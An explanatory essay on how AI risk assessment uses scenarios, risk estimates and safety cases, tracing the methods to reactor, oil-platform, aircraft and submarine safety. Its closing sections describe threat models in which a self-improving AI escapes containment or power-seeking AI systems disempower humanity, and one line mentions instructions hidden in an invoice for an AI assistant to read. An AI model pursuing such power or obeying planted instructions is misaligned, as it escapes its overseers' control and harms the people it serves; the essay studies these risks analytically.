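# Scenario building and risk quantification in AI risk assessment: why they developed separately and how they differ

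## What a scenario, an estimate and a safety case are

AI risk assessment means finding out how an AI system could cause harm and judging whether the danger is small enough to accept. The term covers several different activities. Scenario building traces the chains of events that could lead from a system to a harm. Risk quantification puts numbers on how likely those chains are and how bad their results would be. A safety case uses evidence to argue, step by step, that people can safely use a system for a particular purpose. People often confuse these, partly because one assessor may do all three for the same system, and partly because authors use the same words for different things.

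A hypothetical product helps to show how a scenario, an estimate and a safety case differ. Suppose a software company has built an AI office assistant that reads a firm's email, learns how each correspondent writes, drafts replies and fills in invoices. Criminals could use the same abilities for payment fraud, in which they pose as a regular supplier and ask the accounts clerk to send the next payment to a new bank account. Before release, the company hires an assessor to examine this risk.

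The assessor could hand over a map of pathways. One of them might run like this:

1. A criminal group opens an account with the assistant.
2. The group feeds it stolen emails between a supplier and a customer.
3. The assistant writes a request to change the bank details, in the supplier's style and at a natural point in the correspondence.
4. The customer's clerk believes the request.
5. Nobody at the customer phones the supplier to check.
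6. The payment goes out, and the bank cannot get it back.

Other pathways could start with a dishonest employee, or with instructions that a criminal has hidden in an invoice for the assistant to read.

The assessor could instead give an estimate, such as a range in euros for firms' yearly losses to this kind of fraud with and without the assistant on the market. Or the company could receive a safety case, which is a document arguing that it may release the assistant to business customers whose identity it has checked, because tests show that the assistant gives fraudsters no real help. A safety case may contain neither a full map nor a figure in euros.

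### Hazard, harm and pathway

A hazard is a source of possible harm, in this case the assistant's ability to imitate a supplier. The harm is the damage that results, in this case the lost money. A pathway is a chain of events that leads from the hazard to the harm.

A risk depends on both a hazard and the safeguards against it. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gives the example of the ocean, a hazard that poses a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat but a small one to someone on the liner Queen Elizabeth. The paper expresses this roughly as risk = hazard / safeguards, so adding safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. Awareness of a hazard is also a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner is in less danger from it.

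The distinction matters for AI because most published tests measure what a model can do. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that such abilities are only the source of risk. An assistant that writes flawless fraudulent supplier letters is equally capable whether or not the recipients phone to check, but the expected losses could differ greatly. For the same reason, a capability threshold (a level of ability that triggers safeguards) differs from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood and severity of harm.

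Authors distinguish hazards from events in different ways. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the International Organization for Standardization's definitions, in which a hazard is a property, condition or state that can cause harm, and an event is something that happens. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts any event or activity with the potential to cause harm as a hazard. The fraudulent email is therefore a hazard under the report's definition, but an event along the pathway under the standards body's. The choice matters little as long as an author uses it consistently.

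What a usable scenario has to contain is less open to dispute. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, ask for the hazard that starts the chain, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the barriers that may stop them, and the final harm. The fraud pathway above has all of these. The stolen emails are a precondition and the phone call is a barrier. (All but one of these authors, like all of Murray's, worked at SaferAI, an organisation that wrote or co-wrote much of the case for joining pathways to numbers.)

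Laying out the steps also shows where AI makes a difference. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related case, in which criminals attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. AI gathers the targets' email addresses and writes both the malicious code and the messages that carry it. Each step then takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. The field calls this increase uplift. Assessors can measure it only against a baseline, so the fraud estimate needs a figure for a world without the assistant.

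### Risk as three questions

Kaplan and Garrick held that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each line of the answer is a triplet made up of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$. The risk is the whole list:

$$R = \{\langle s_i, p_i, x_i \rangle\}, \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots, N$$

For the office assistant, the map of pathways shows what can happen, and the estimate gives how likely it is and what the consequences would be. In a footnote, Kaplan and Garrick define a hazard as the list of scenarios and their consequences without the probabilities. A map that notes how bad each ending would be, but not how likely, fits that definition fairly well.

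TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an engineering textbook, gives a shorter and more common definition: the probability of an undesired event multiplied by its consequences, expressed in units such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this misleading and preferred to describe risk as probability *and* consequence. For example, a certain loss of €1,000 every year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of losing €1 billion have the same product, but hardly anyone would treat them as the same risk, least of all someone who could not survive the larger loss.

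So they kept the whole list and drew it as a curve. The analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds up the probabilities from the worst one downwards, so each point on the curve gives the chance of a loss at least that large. They ended up with a family of curves rather than one because an analyst is also unsure where the curve lies.

Since nobody has yet released the assistant, the probability here is what Kaplan and Garrick called a degree of belief. They distinguished this from a frequency, which is also often called a probability but is the measurable result of repeated trials. They calibrated degrees of belief with a basket of 1,000 numbered coupons. A probability of 0.632 means the confidence one feels that a blind draw will give number 632 or lower, and the same figure can then express confidence in a one-off event. It follows that a shortage of data is no reason to avoid probabilities,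 and that a risk depends on who is assessing it. To illustrate the second point, they recalled a man in Los Angeles who would have called reaching into his mailbox perfectly safe because he didn't know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it.

Any such list can be criticised for leaving out the scenarios nobody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism and added a line $N+1$, labelled "other", for everything missing. This turns a vague worry into a question about what probability to assign to the extra line. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in that category has happened so far. That evidence has some value for a power station that has operated for decades, but none for an assistant that nobody has used yet.

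Estimates can be coarse. Ziosi and colleagues cite the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accepts a verbal score such as "moderate" or "critical", a grid of likelihood and impact with entries such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or ranges of percentages and euros. Some authors therefore call the general activity "risk estimation" and use "quantification" only for numerical estimates.

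### The parts of a safety case

The UK Ministry of Defence's guidance for its equipment projects, ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), defines a safety case as a structured argument, with a body of evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to the most capable AI systems. It stresses that a safety case is about an outcome, so the document has to explain why the developer's tests show the system to be safe enough, not just list them. The starting assumption is that the system is unsafe.

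Whether a system is "safe enough" depends on two decisions, the first of which is where to set the limit on risk. Buhl and colleagues use the phrase to mean that the system poses no unacceptable risk. In an illustrative sketch, they call a risk unacceptable if the yearly chance of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is one in ten million or higher. Setting the limit is a value judgement, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) leaves it to whoever weighs the system's benefits against its dangers, so the safety case takes the limit as given. The company's board or a regulator, for example, might decide that better office software justifies a slight rise in payment fraud.

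The other decision is the context: who can use the system and how, which safeguards are running, and how long the argument is meant to hold. A company might argue that an assistant is safe when verified firms use it through the company's own servers, under monitoring. That argument would not support letting anyone download the model, because they could then switch the monitoring off.

A safety case is made up of claims, which are statements that are either true or false. The top claim for the assistant might be that its release to verified business customers will not raise payment fraud beyond the agreed limit. Nobody can test that directly, so the people writing the safety case break it into smaller claims until they reach ones that evidence can settle. Goemans and colleagues mainly use two methods. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, for instance one for criminals who open their own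 accounts and one for criminals who take over a customer's. Substitution replaces a claim that is hard to test with a similar one that is easier to test. For example, "the assistant is no help to fraudsters" becomes "in a trial, clerks believed its messages no more often than messages fraudsters wrote without it". Decomposition works only if the parts cover everything, and the substitution in this example works only if the clerks in the trial resemble real ones. The writers have to state each of these assumptions as a separate claim.

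The argument is the reasoning that connects claims to each other and to the evidence. Authors also use this term inconsistently, some for a single link and others for the whole structure. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) call the link an "argument step" and keep "argument" for the whole tree.

Evidence can be a test result, a usage log, a mathematical proof or an expert's opinion. Bloomfield and Rushby add a demand that is easy to overlook: evidence has to do more than fit the claim, because it must also fit the opposite claim badly. One of the measures they describe uses two probabilities. Let $a$ be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $b$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The measure is then

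$$\frac{a - b}{a + b}$$

Suppose a tester types "help me defraud this supplier's customer" and the assistant refuses. The refusal is weak evidence of safety, because an assistant that was very useful to careful criminals would probably refuse such a blunt request too. The two probabilities are therefore nearly equal, and the measure is close to zero. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating the measure, because most of the benefit comes from asking the question.

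A defeater is a reason why a claim or a step in the argument might fail. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar and Hunter, 2026) gives overly strict claims, unreliable evidence and gaps in reasoning as examples. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish an undercutting defeater, which shows that the evidence is too weak for the claim, from a rebutting defeater, which is evidence that the claim is false. The blunt test request is open to an undercutting defeater, because real criminals would instead ask for a polite letter about new bank details. If a log from a pilot project showed that a user had obtained such a letter and stolen money with it, that would be a rebutting defeater.

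Under the rules in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a claim with an open defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it, up to the top one, until the assessors deal with the defeater. They may show that the objection fails, change the argument or the system to meet it, or accept what remains as a known doubt.

### Two contrasts

The contrast between pathways and numbers lies inside a single thing, the risk model. Touzet and colleagues define risk modelling as the two together, on the grounds that numbers without pathways cannot give a full picture and pathways without numbers cannot support a decision about trade-offs. A finished model yields statements of the kind Murray and colleagues aim for, such as 90% confidence that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion if a model scores above a certain mark on a test. A map with no numbers is half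 of a risk model. (The term itself needs watching: Goemans and colleagues use "risk model" for a combination of attacker, method and target with no numbers in it, which Touzet and colleagues would regard as the outline of a scenario.)

Risk models and safety cases serve different purposes. People who build a risk model try to map every pathway to harm, because omitting one makes the total risk estimate too low. Someone writing a safety case needs only enough evidence to support the argument, and Touzet and colleagues describe the task as finding the "minimum set of evidence" that makes a credible argument for the system's safety.

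That search for minimum evidence is part of making a safety case. Writers often attribute it to risk quantification instead, and contrast it with scenario builders' aim of covering everything. But quantification doesn't call for little evidence, because an estimate of fraud losses, like any other estimate, improves with more pathways and more data.

People probably confuse risk models with safety cases because both can contain numbers, though the numbers mean different things. A risk model might include an estimate that a filter stops 90% of fraudulent requests, while a safety case might include 90% confidence in the claim that "the filter is good enough". The first number describes events in the world and the second describes the strength of an argument, and a safety case doesn't need either. Goemans and colleagues stated their limit in words because they thought nobody could yet check a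 numerical one reliably.

The word "minimum" also comes from a critic, and safety engineers might not accept it. The Ministry of Defence wants a safety case to bring together all of a project's safety information, and Bloomfield and Rushby want a comprehensive search for defeaters. Risk modellers don't map everything either. Murray and colleagues write that not all scenarios can or need to be modelled, and they pick representative ones. Safety cases and risk models differ in what would count as finished. If the assistant refused to write anything about a change of bank details, and good tests confirmed it, the company might need no further argument about this type of fraud, even if it never learned how often clerks forget to phone the supplier.

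## Reactors, submarines and aircraft, 1965 to 2011: where the methods came from

AI risk assessors borrowed scenarios, estimates and safety cases from engineers who work on reactors, oil platforms, submarines and aircraft. The engineers developed these methods separately, at different times and for people with different decisions to make, often after an accident.

### Pass or fail

Regulators and designers traditionally check a nuclear reactor without using probabilities. They settle on a short list of severe accidents, called design basis accidents, and the designer has to show that the plant would survive each one.

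A typical entry is a break in a large coolant pipe. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are still decaying, so a plant that loses its cooling water must replace it quickly or the fuel will melt. The analyst assumes that the pipe breaks, that the worst single failure in the safety systems also occurs, and perhaps that the operators respond slowly, then calculates how hot the fuel would get. The design passes if the temperature stays below a fixed limit.

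This is called deterministic analysis. Touzet and colleagues explain that its pessimism provides a safety margin, since a plant that can survive the worst case should cope with milder ones. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) glossary entry *Deterministic (probabilistic)* describes the chosen accidents as a "predetermined bounding subset". The argument works only if they are in fact "bounding", meaning at least as severe as every accident left off the list.

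The arrangement suits a licensing office because the designer knows what to build, the official knows what to check, and they need not argue about whether a pipe breaks once in a thousand years or once in ten thousand. But a pass doesn't show how safe the plant is, and the list may miss accidents in which several small faults combine. Probabilistic analysis tries to cover these too. Its practitioners look for as many accident sequences as they can, use realistic assumptions instead of pessimistic ones, and estimate the likelihood and consequences of each sequence rather than passing or failing the plant.

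### The Reactor Safety Study of 1975

In 1957 a US government study known as WASH-740 put an upper bound on the damage that a large reactor accident could do, but it gave no probability for such an accident. According to *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), people at the time did not think anyone could estimate one. The public therefore had an alarming figure for the damage without any estimate of how likely it was.

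The Atomic Energy Commission, which then both promoted and regulated nuclear power, wanted to show that such accidents were very unlikely. In 1972 it brought in Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), to estimate their probability. Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's safety experts, supported the idea but wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" (American Nuclear Society, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

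Sixty people and consultants spent three years on the work. The NRC had taken over as regulator by the time they finished, so it published the result as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number. Rasmussen's team took their methods from the Defense Department and NASA, and combined two kinds of diagram.

An event tree starts with a failure in the plant and runs forward in time. It forks at each safety system, with one branch for success and one for failure, and every path from start to end is a scenario. The team drew thousands of these paths.

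A fault tree supplies the probabilities at the forks. The analyst starts with the failure of a system and works backward to its causes, joining them with "and" or "or". Lewis and colleagues give the example of two open valves side by side on a water line. The flow stops only if both close, so the analyst joins the two failures with "and". A pump that needs both electricity and an open valve stops if it loses either, so the analyst joins those failures with "or". If the failures are independent and their probabilities are small, the probability of an "and" is the product of the individual probabilities, and the probability of an "or" is approximately their sum. The analyst can then use data on pumps, valves and human errors to estimate the probability that the whole system will fail, even if it never has.

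In the last step, the team combined the possible releases of radioactivity with weather records and census data, and used a computer to calculate the health effects of 140,000 combinations.

They put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. The United States expected to have 100 reactors by about 1980, which made the chance of a melt somewhere in the country 1 in 200 a year. Most melts would do little harm outside the plant. The likeliest outcome was less than one death and under $1 million of damage to other people's property. A disaster needed a large release, the wrong weather and a big population nearby, all at once:

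| Early deaths | Chance per plant per year |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 3 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100 million |
| 3,300 (the largest value in the study) | about 1 in a billion |

These are points on the kind of curve that Kaplan and Garrick used six years later to define risk. The team thought the true probabilities might be up to five times higher or lower.

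The executive summary compared these figures with more familiar dangers. A hundred reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. That comparison counted only early deaths. Further on, the summary reported that a rarer accident, with a yearly chance of one in a million per reactor, would also cause about 170 extra cancers a year, most of them over a few decades. Rasmussen's team did not say whether the risk was acceptable. They thought a broader part of society should judge that.

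### When backups fail together

The arithmetic of an event tree is easy, and it's also easy to get badly wrong. Suppose a plant loses its normal cooling with a probability of 0.01 a year. It has two backup systems, each of which fails 0.02 of the time, and the core melts only if both fail. The tree has three paths:

| What happens after the first event | Yearly probability if the backups are independent | Yearly probability if the second fails half the time when the first has failed |
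|---|---|---|
| First backup works | 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 | 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0098 |
| First backup fails, second works | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.000196 | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0001 |
| Both backups fail | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000004 | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0001 |

Dependence between the backups makes a meltdown 25 times as frequent, on average once in 10,000 years instead of once in 250,000.

A half is a plausible figure. Suppose each backup has a 0.01 chance of a broken pump and a 0.01 chance of having no electricity, and the two backups share one electricity supply. When the first backup fails, there is about a 50% chance that the supply caused it, in which case the second has no power either. An engineer who tested each backup on its own would find that it failed about 2% of the time. Those results would be correct, but multiplying them together would understate the chance of both backups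 failing.

Lewis and colleagues thought WASH-1400 had handled this problem poorly. Their main example came from a boiling-water reactor, a type that operators shut down by driving control rods into the core. Rasmussen's team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods would all fail to go in. The chance for a single rod was about 1 in 10,000, or $10^{-4}$. If the rods fail independently, the chance for all three is

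$$(10^{-4})^3 = 10^{-12}$$

The team also tried a pessimistic model, in which all the rods fail on one in every hundred occasions when one does. That gives $10^{-2} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-6}$, a million times more. They didn't know which model was closer to the truth, so they took the geometric mean:

$$\sqrt{10^{-12} \times 10^{-6}} = 10^{-9}$$

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". Nobody believed the lower figure, and there was no reason to put the answer midway between the lower and upper figures on a logarithmic scale. An ordinary average would have been about 500 times higher.

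Testers in Germany had once found the shutdown system of an American-designed reactor out of action. NRC staff used that single failure, in 659 reactor-years of operation, to estimate that a shutdown system would fail in about 6 of every 100,000 emergencies, four to five times the WASH-1400 figure. The error in the WASH-1400 figure may therefore have been modest, but the WASH-1400 team had no way of knowing that when they chose their average.

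In March 1975, seven months before WASH-1400 came out, a cable fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama caused dependent failures. Builders had broken the rules on keeping cables apart, so the fire disabled several safety systems that were supposed to back each other up. After five and a half hours the operators had lost control of all eleven relief valves, and the only water still going into the reactor came from a pump meant for another job. They repaired the valves in time. WASH-1400 still did not present fire as an important way for accidents to start.

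Rasmussen's team added an analysis of the fire to their final report, and Lewis and colleagues found a mistake in it. The last four valves had failed after five and a half hours because they all ran on compressed air from the same tank, and the tank had run out. To estimate how likely the valves had been to fail sooner, the team instead assumed that they failed at random with an average life of five and a half hours, which gives a probability of $1 - e^{-1}$, or 63%. Lewis and colleagues remarked that the same formula would give a car that gets 250 miles from a full tank of petrol about a 15% chance of getting 500 from the next.

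The analysts made that error because they assigned a number to a step without asking what caused it, not because they lacked data. Mapping the causes would have led them to the air tank.

### The review, and Three Mile Island

The NRC had set up the review in 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study. Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, led a group that deliberately included both past critics and defenders of WASH-1400.

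The reviewers judged the method sound but could not tell whether the figure for core melts was too high or too low, since some errors pushed it up and others down. The team had given operators no credit for improvising, for example, although improvisation had saved Browns Ferry. But the reviewers were sure that the margins of error were "greatly understated". Lewis agreed in a television interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the findings might be right and that nobody could measure whether they were.

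American operators had run their largest commercial reactors for about 300 reactor-years without a core melt, which was too little experience to show whether the true rate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year or ten times higher. The expected number of melts over that period was 0.015 at the lower rate and 0.15 at the higher one, so in both cases the most likely observation was no melts.

Completeness was another difficulty. Rasmussen's team had admitted that they could not prove they had found every accident, though they thought it unlikely that they had missed an important one. Lewis and colleagues replied that no tree can be mathematically complete, so the analyst has to show with reasonable assurance that only small contributions are missing. They were not convinced that this had been shown for fires, earthquakes and human error. Since these causes can knock out many systems at once, they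 wanted plants to be protected against them directly, whatever their estimated probability.

The reviewers advised the NRC to use the trees to estimate probabilities where data were good. Where data were poor, it could still use them to find out how accidents unfold, but should state the limits of its knowledge "without pressure to quantify" what nobody could quantify beyond rough bounds. They also trusted the study's ranking of accidents more than its absolute figures. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, was more doubtful than the rest and questioned whether the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the upper limit set by experience.

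The NRC accepted the criticism in a statement of January 1979, which one of its lawyers, Stephen Lewis (1979), sent to a licensing appeal board that March. The commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for overall accident risk as reliable. A note to the statement records the physicist Harold Lewis's view that the summary was a public statement that reactors were safe and did not belong in the report. So people had used an estimate as a safety argument without anyone setting out the argument or inviting challenges to it.

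The same statement supported wider use of the method, but staff took it as a warning to stay away. Thomas Wellock, the commission's historian, describes the mood in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history: "PRA was dead. For two months." (PRA stands for probabilistic risk assessment.)

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island blamed a series of human, institutional and mechanical failures, including poor training, for turning a minor incident into a serious one.

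The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island was a small leak that operators made worse, and planning for a short list of large pipe breaks does not prepare a plant for that. WASH-1400 had identified small leaks and human error as major contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding.

So the accident vindicated the study's account of how a core melt could happen, but gave much less support to its estimate of how likely one was. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in the few hundred reactor-years that American plants had run by then was only about 2%. One accident is weak evidence, and this core melted only partly and stayed inside its vessel, but nothing about it suggests that Rasmussen's team had overestimated the risk.

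Official inquiries into the accident recommended more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was calling it important for licensing, new designs and research. Wellock thinks the method did better once nobody needed it to prove that reactors were the safest of all technologies, and engineers could use it to find and fix weak points. They had begun doing so earlier. By 1978 they had dealt with a faulty valve arrangement at the affected reactors, which was the largest single contributor to the risk of a core melt in one of the two designs Rasmussen's team studied.

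### The British safety case

British regulators took a different approach. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to 1965, in the British nuclear industry. Safety cases suited a style of regulation in which the state sets a goal and the operator has to show how a particular plant meets it. For example, the operator has to explain why a wall makes people safe in that plant, rather than just show an inspector that it is as thick as a rulebook requires.

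The approach spread after the oil platform Piper Alpha exploded and burned in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Maintenance workers had taken a safety valve off a pump and closed the pipe with a metal plate. The night shift didn't know this and started the pump, and gas leaked out and ignited. The fire pumps should have started automatically, but the crew had switched them to manual control to protect divers working near the water intakes. No diagram of the equipment would show that the crew had disabled this defence for such an ordinary reason.

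Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. He recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, covering its management as well as its machinery, and regulations made this compulsory from 1992. He also recommended that operators use quantified risk assessment to support some of their claims, such as the claim that a refuge would protect the crew from fire long enough for them to escape. British safety cases have therefore contained risk estimates for decades, as evidence for particular claims.

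### What was wrong with the Nimrod case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct and ignited. Design changes over several decades had brought the fuel and the duct close together.

BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, had drawn up a safety case for the Ministry of Defence only a few years before, to find dangers like this one. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the government's review, concluded in 2009 that careful work on the safety case would have uncovered the danger.

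He traced the failure to an assumption, shared by nearly everyone involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for over 30 years. They therefore treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that it was safe. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified but presented the work as complete, and the ministry's team accepted it. An outside company that was supposed to give independent advice approved the work without having read the manufacturer's reports.

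Haddon-Cave thought safety cases were already too long, and adding pages would not have helped. He proposed calling them "risk cases" so that authors would start by looking for danger, and he wanted them to be short and written by people who knew the equipment. Feakins and colleagues note that the Ministry of Defence and other authorities considered risk cases but rejected them. Feakins and colleagues call the underlying problem "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its authors already believe.

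### Leveson's critique and the replies

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies the safety of complex systems, drew a harsher conclusion in 2011. She argued that when a company asks its engineers to make the case that a system is safe, the task itself leads them to look for evidence that it is and unintentionally overlook evidence that it isn't. People who have spent years on a design are especially prone to this confirmation bias.

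Leveson's second objection, according to Touzet and colleagues' summary of her paper, was that a logically convincing argument can make readers feel the matter is closed when there are plausible failures that nobody examined. A better argument may make these omissions harder to notice. She recommended that the people writing the argument instead try to show that the system is unsafe and report how far they got.

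Safety-case specialists had anticipated some of this. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who did much to develop the diagrams that engineers use to lay out safety arguments, had published his own list of bad practices in 2008. One of them was "shelf-ware", a safety case that its authors finish, file and never open again. Kelly saw these practices as abuses of a useful method and thought the solution was to practise it properly. Under the British defence standard in force from 2007, contractors already had to keep challenging their arguments and look for evidence against them.

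Bloomfield and Rushby went further and made doubt part of the method, which requires a search for defeaters and evidence that would be unlikely if the claim were false. The Nimrod's 30 years of flying fail that test, because an aircraft with a rare but deadly fire hazard could easily fly that long before the conditions for a fire came together.

Feakins and colleagues, two of whom work on safety assurance at York, argue that a safety case should grow out of risk management that starts with the design and continues until the system is scrapped. The people writing the case then collect evidence about hazards throughout, instead of looking for reassurance at the end.

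These replies deal with confirmation bias better than with the unexamined failures. A search for defeaters starts from claims that somebody has already made. If none of those claims concerns fuel reaching a hot duct, even honest searchers may never consider it. Someone has to go through the aircraft asking what could burn, which is scenario building. Leveson's own remedy, trying to show that a system is unsafe, also has a limit. If the attempt fails, somebody must decide whether it was good enough, and that decision needs an argument. The Nimrod can't settle the dispute, because its safety case was bad by anyone's standards, including Kelly's.

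### SUBSAFE

Leveson recommends a model from the US Navy. In April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep-diving test with 129 people on board. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme deliberately limited to providing "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull stays watertight and that the boat can recover if it floods.

SUBSAFE certification requires what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, which Touzet and colleagues describe as statements of fact based on observations, measurements or tests that someone else can check. Work without this evidence is not certified, regardless of who did it or how well. The evidence may be a number, such as the pressure that a section of hull withstood. But SUBSAFE does not accept probabilities, such as an estimate that a joint has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, because nobody can verify them. Kaplan and Garrick would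 call that estimate a degree of belief.

The Navy also divides the responsibility among design, control of materials, and fabrication with testing, which are separate enough to check one another. This prevents the people who made a part from approving it without proper checks, the way the Nimrod's makers and reviewers did.

SUBSAFE still uses scenarios. Its engineers list hazards and use event trees and fault trees to trace how a fire or a failed system could lead to the loss of the boat. Instead of assigning probabilities, they show by test that the boat can withstand the scenario. This works because steel can be tested. The approach is harder to apply to a technology with no record. Touzet and colleagues point to an analysis by Depetro and colleagues (2021), who did estimate likelihoods for fires in new lithium-ion submarine batteries, in order to improve the design.

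The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine since the programme began. That record is impressive, but we can't use it to separate the effect of the ban on probabilities from the effects of strict training, careful paperwork and independent checks.

### Different users, and one industry that combined them

Much of the separation between the methods arose because the people using each one had different questions to answer and little reason to learn the others. A licensing official needs to know whether a design meets the requirements, and deterministic analysis gives a yes or a no. Someone with a limited repair budget needs at least rough probabilities to see which accidents contribute most to the risk. A British operator has to persuade a regulator that a particular plant is safe enough, so it writes an argument. A naval inspector needs facts about a particular hull before signing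 its certificate.

Nuclear regulators, however, had to answer several of these questions about the same plant. They still require designers to show that a plant can withstand the fixed list of severe accidents. Analysts now also carry out probabilistic assessments at three levels. The first estimates how often the core would suffer damage, the second how likely the containment building is to fail and release radioactivity, and the third how the release would affect people and land nearby. In Britain, the safety case uses both kinds of analysis as evidence for its claims.

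Civil aviation now uses a similar mixture. Designers must show that an airliner can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however rarely that happens. Since 2013, international rules have also required safety management systems, in which organisations look for hazards themselves and rate their likelihood and severity. Touzet and colleagues want AI developers to combine the approaches in the same way.

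The two kinds of analysis also make up for each other's weaknesses. A plant can still survive a broken pipe when the probabilities are wrong, as some of Rasmussen's were, because it had to be designed to withstand the break however unlikely it was. If the list of accidents is too short, an analyst using an event tree may find the missing ones, such as a small leak combined with a confused operator, before they happen.

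## AI from 2017 to 2025: pathways without numbers and numbers without pathways

Nuclear analysts could put numbers on their event trees because engineers had kept records of failed pumps and valves. Researchers assessing advanced AI had no such records, and in the early years the systems they worried about did not yet exist. Some described pathways to harm without numbers, while others estimated the risk but said little about how the harm would come about.

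### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, used the reactor analysts' fault tree to study an AI that nobody had built. Their paper, which came out in a journal in 2017, concerns a "seed AI" that could keep improving itself until it far surpassed people in every respect. It might then gain enough power to dominate the world, and use that power to cause a catastrophe. Six things would all have to be true:

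1. An AI can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build a seed AI.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
4. Attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The tree joins these with "and", so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. This is useful even without probabilities because it shows where someone could intervene. Barrett and Baum marked several such places. For example, a board that reviews risky research might stop people from building a seed AI, though it would perhaps have less influence over an AI that emerged from existing networks than over a large, dedicated project.

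Lower in the tree, even the structure was uncertain. Developers could build four kinds of safety measure into a seed AI before it starts to improve itself, such as safe goals, or goals that stay the same as the AI changes. Barrett and Baum could not tell whether one working measure would be enough or whether the AI would need all four, so they labelled the join "AND/OR?".

As a made-up example, suppose each of the four measures has an even chance of failing, independently of the others. If one working measure is enough, safety fails only when all four do, with probability $0.5^4$, or about 6%. If all four must work, the probability of failure is $1 - 0.5^4$, or about 94%. Barrett and Baum suggested that analysts could assign a probability to each version of the join. An analyst with no idea which version was right would weight them equally and arrive at 50%, the same as the assumed chance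 of each measure failing.

Their model therefore used only the values "true" and "false". They hoped later researchers would replace these with probabilities, and thought the great uncertainty was a reason to do this carefully rather than avoid it. But better estimates for the separate events would not help much until somebody worked out how the events combine.

### Six premises multiplied together

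Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, did give numbers. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), first made public in April 2021, considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research, they make plans and carry them out, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

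His argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. He estimated the probability of each one on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
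| Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of humanity's possible futures | 95% | 5.1% |

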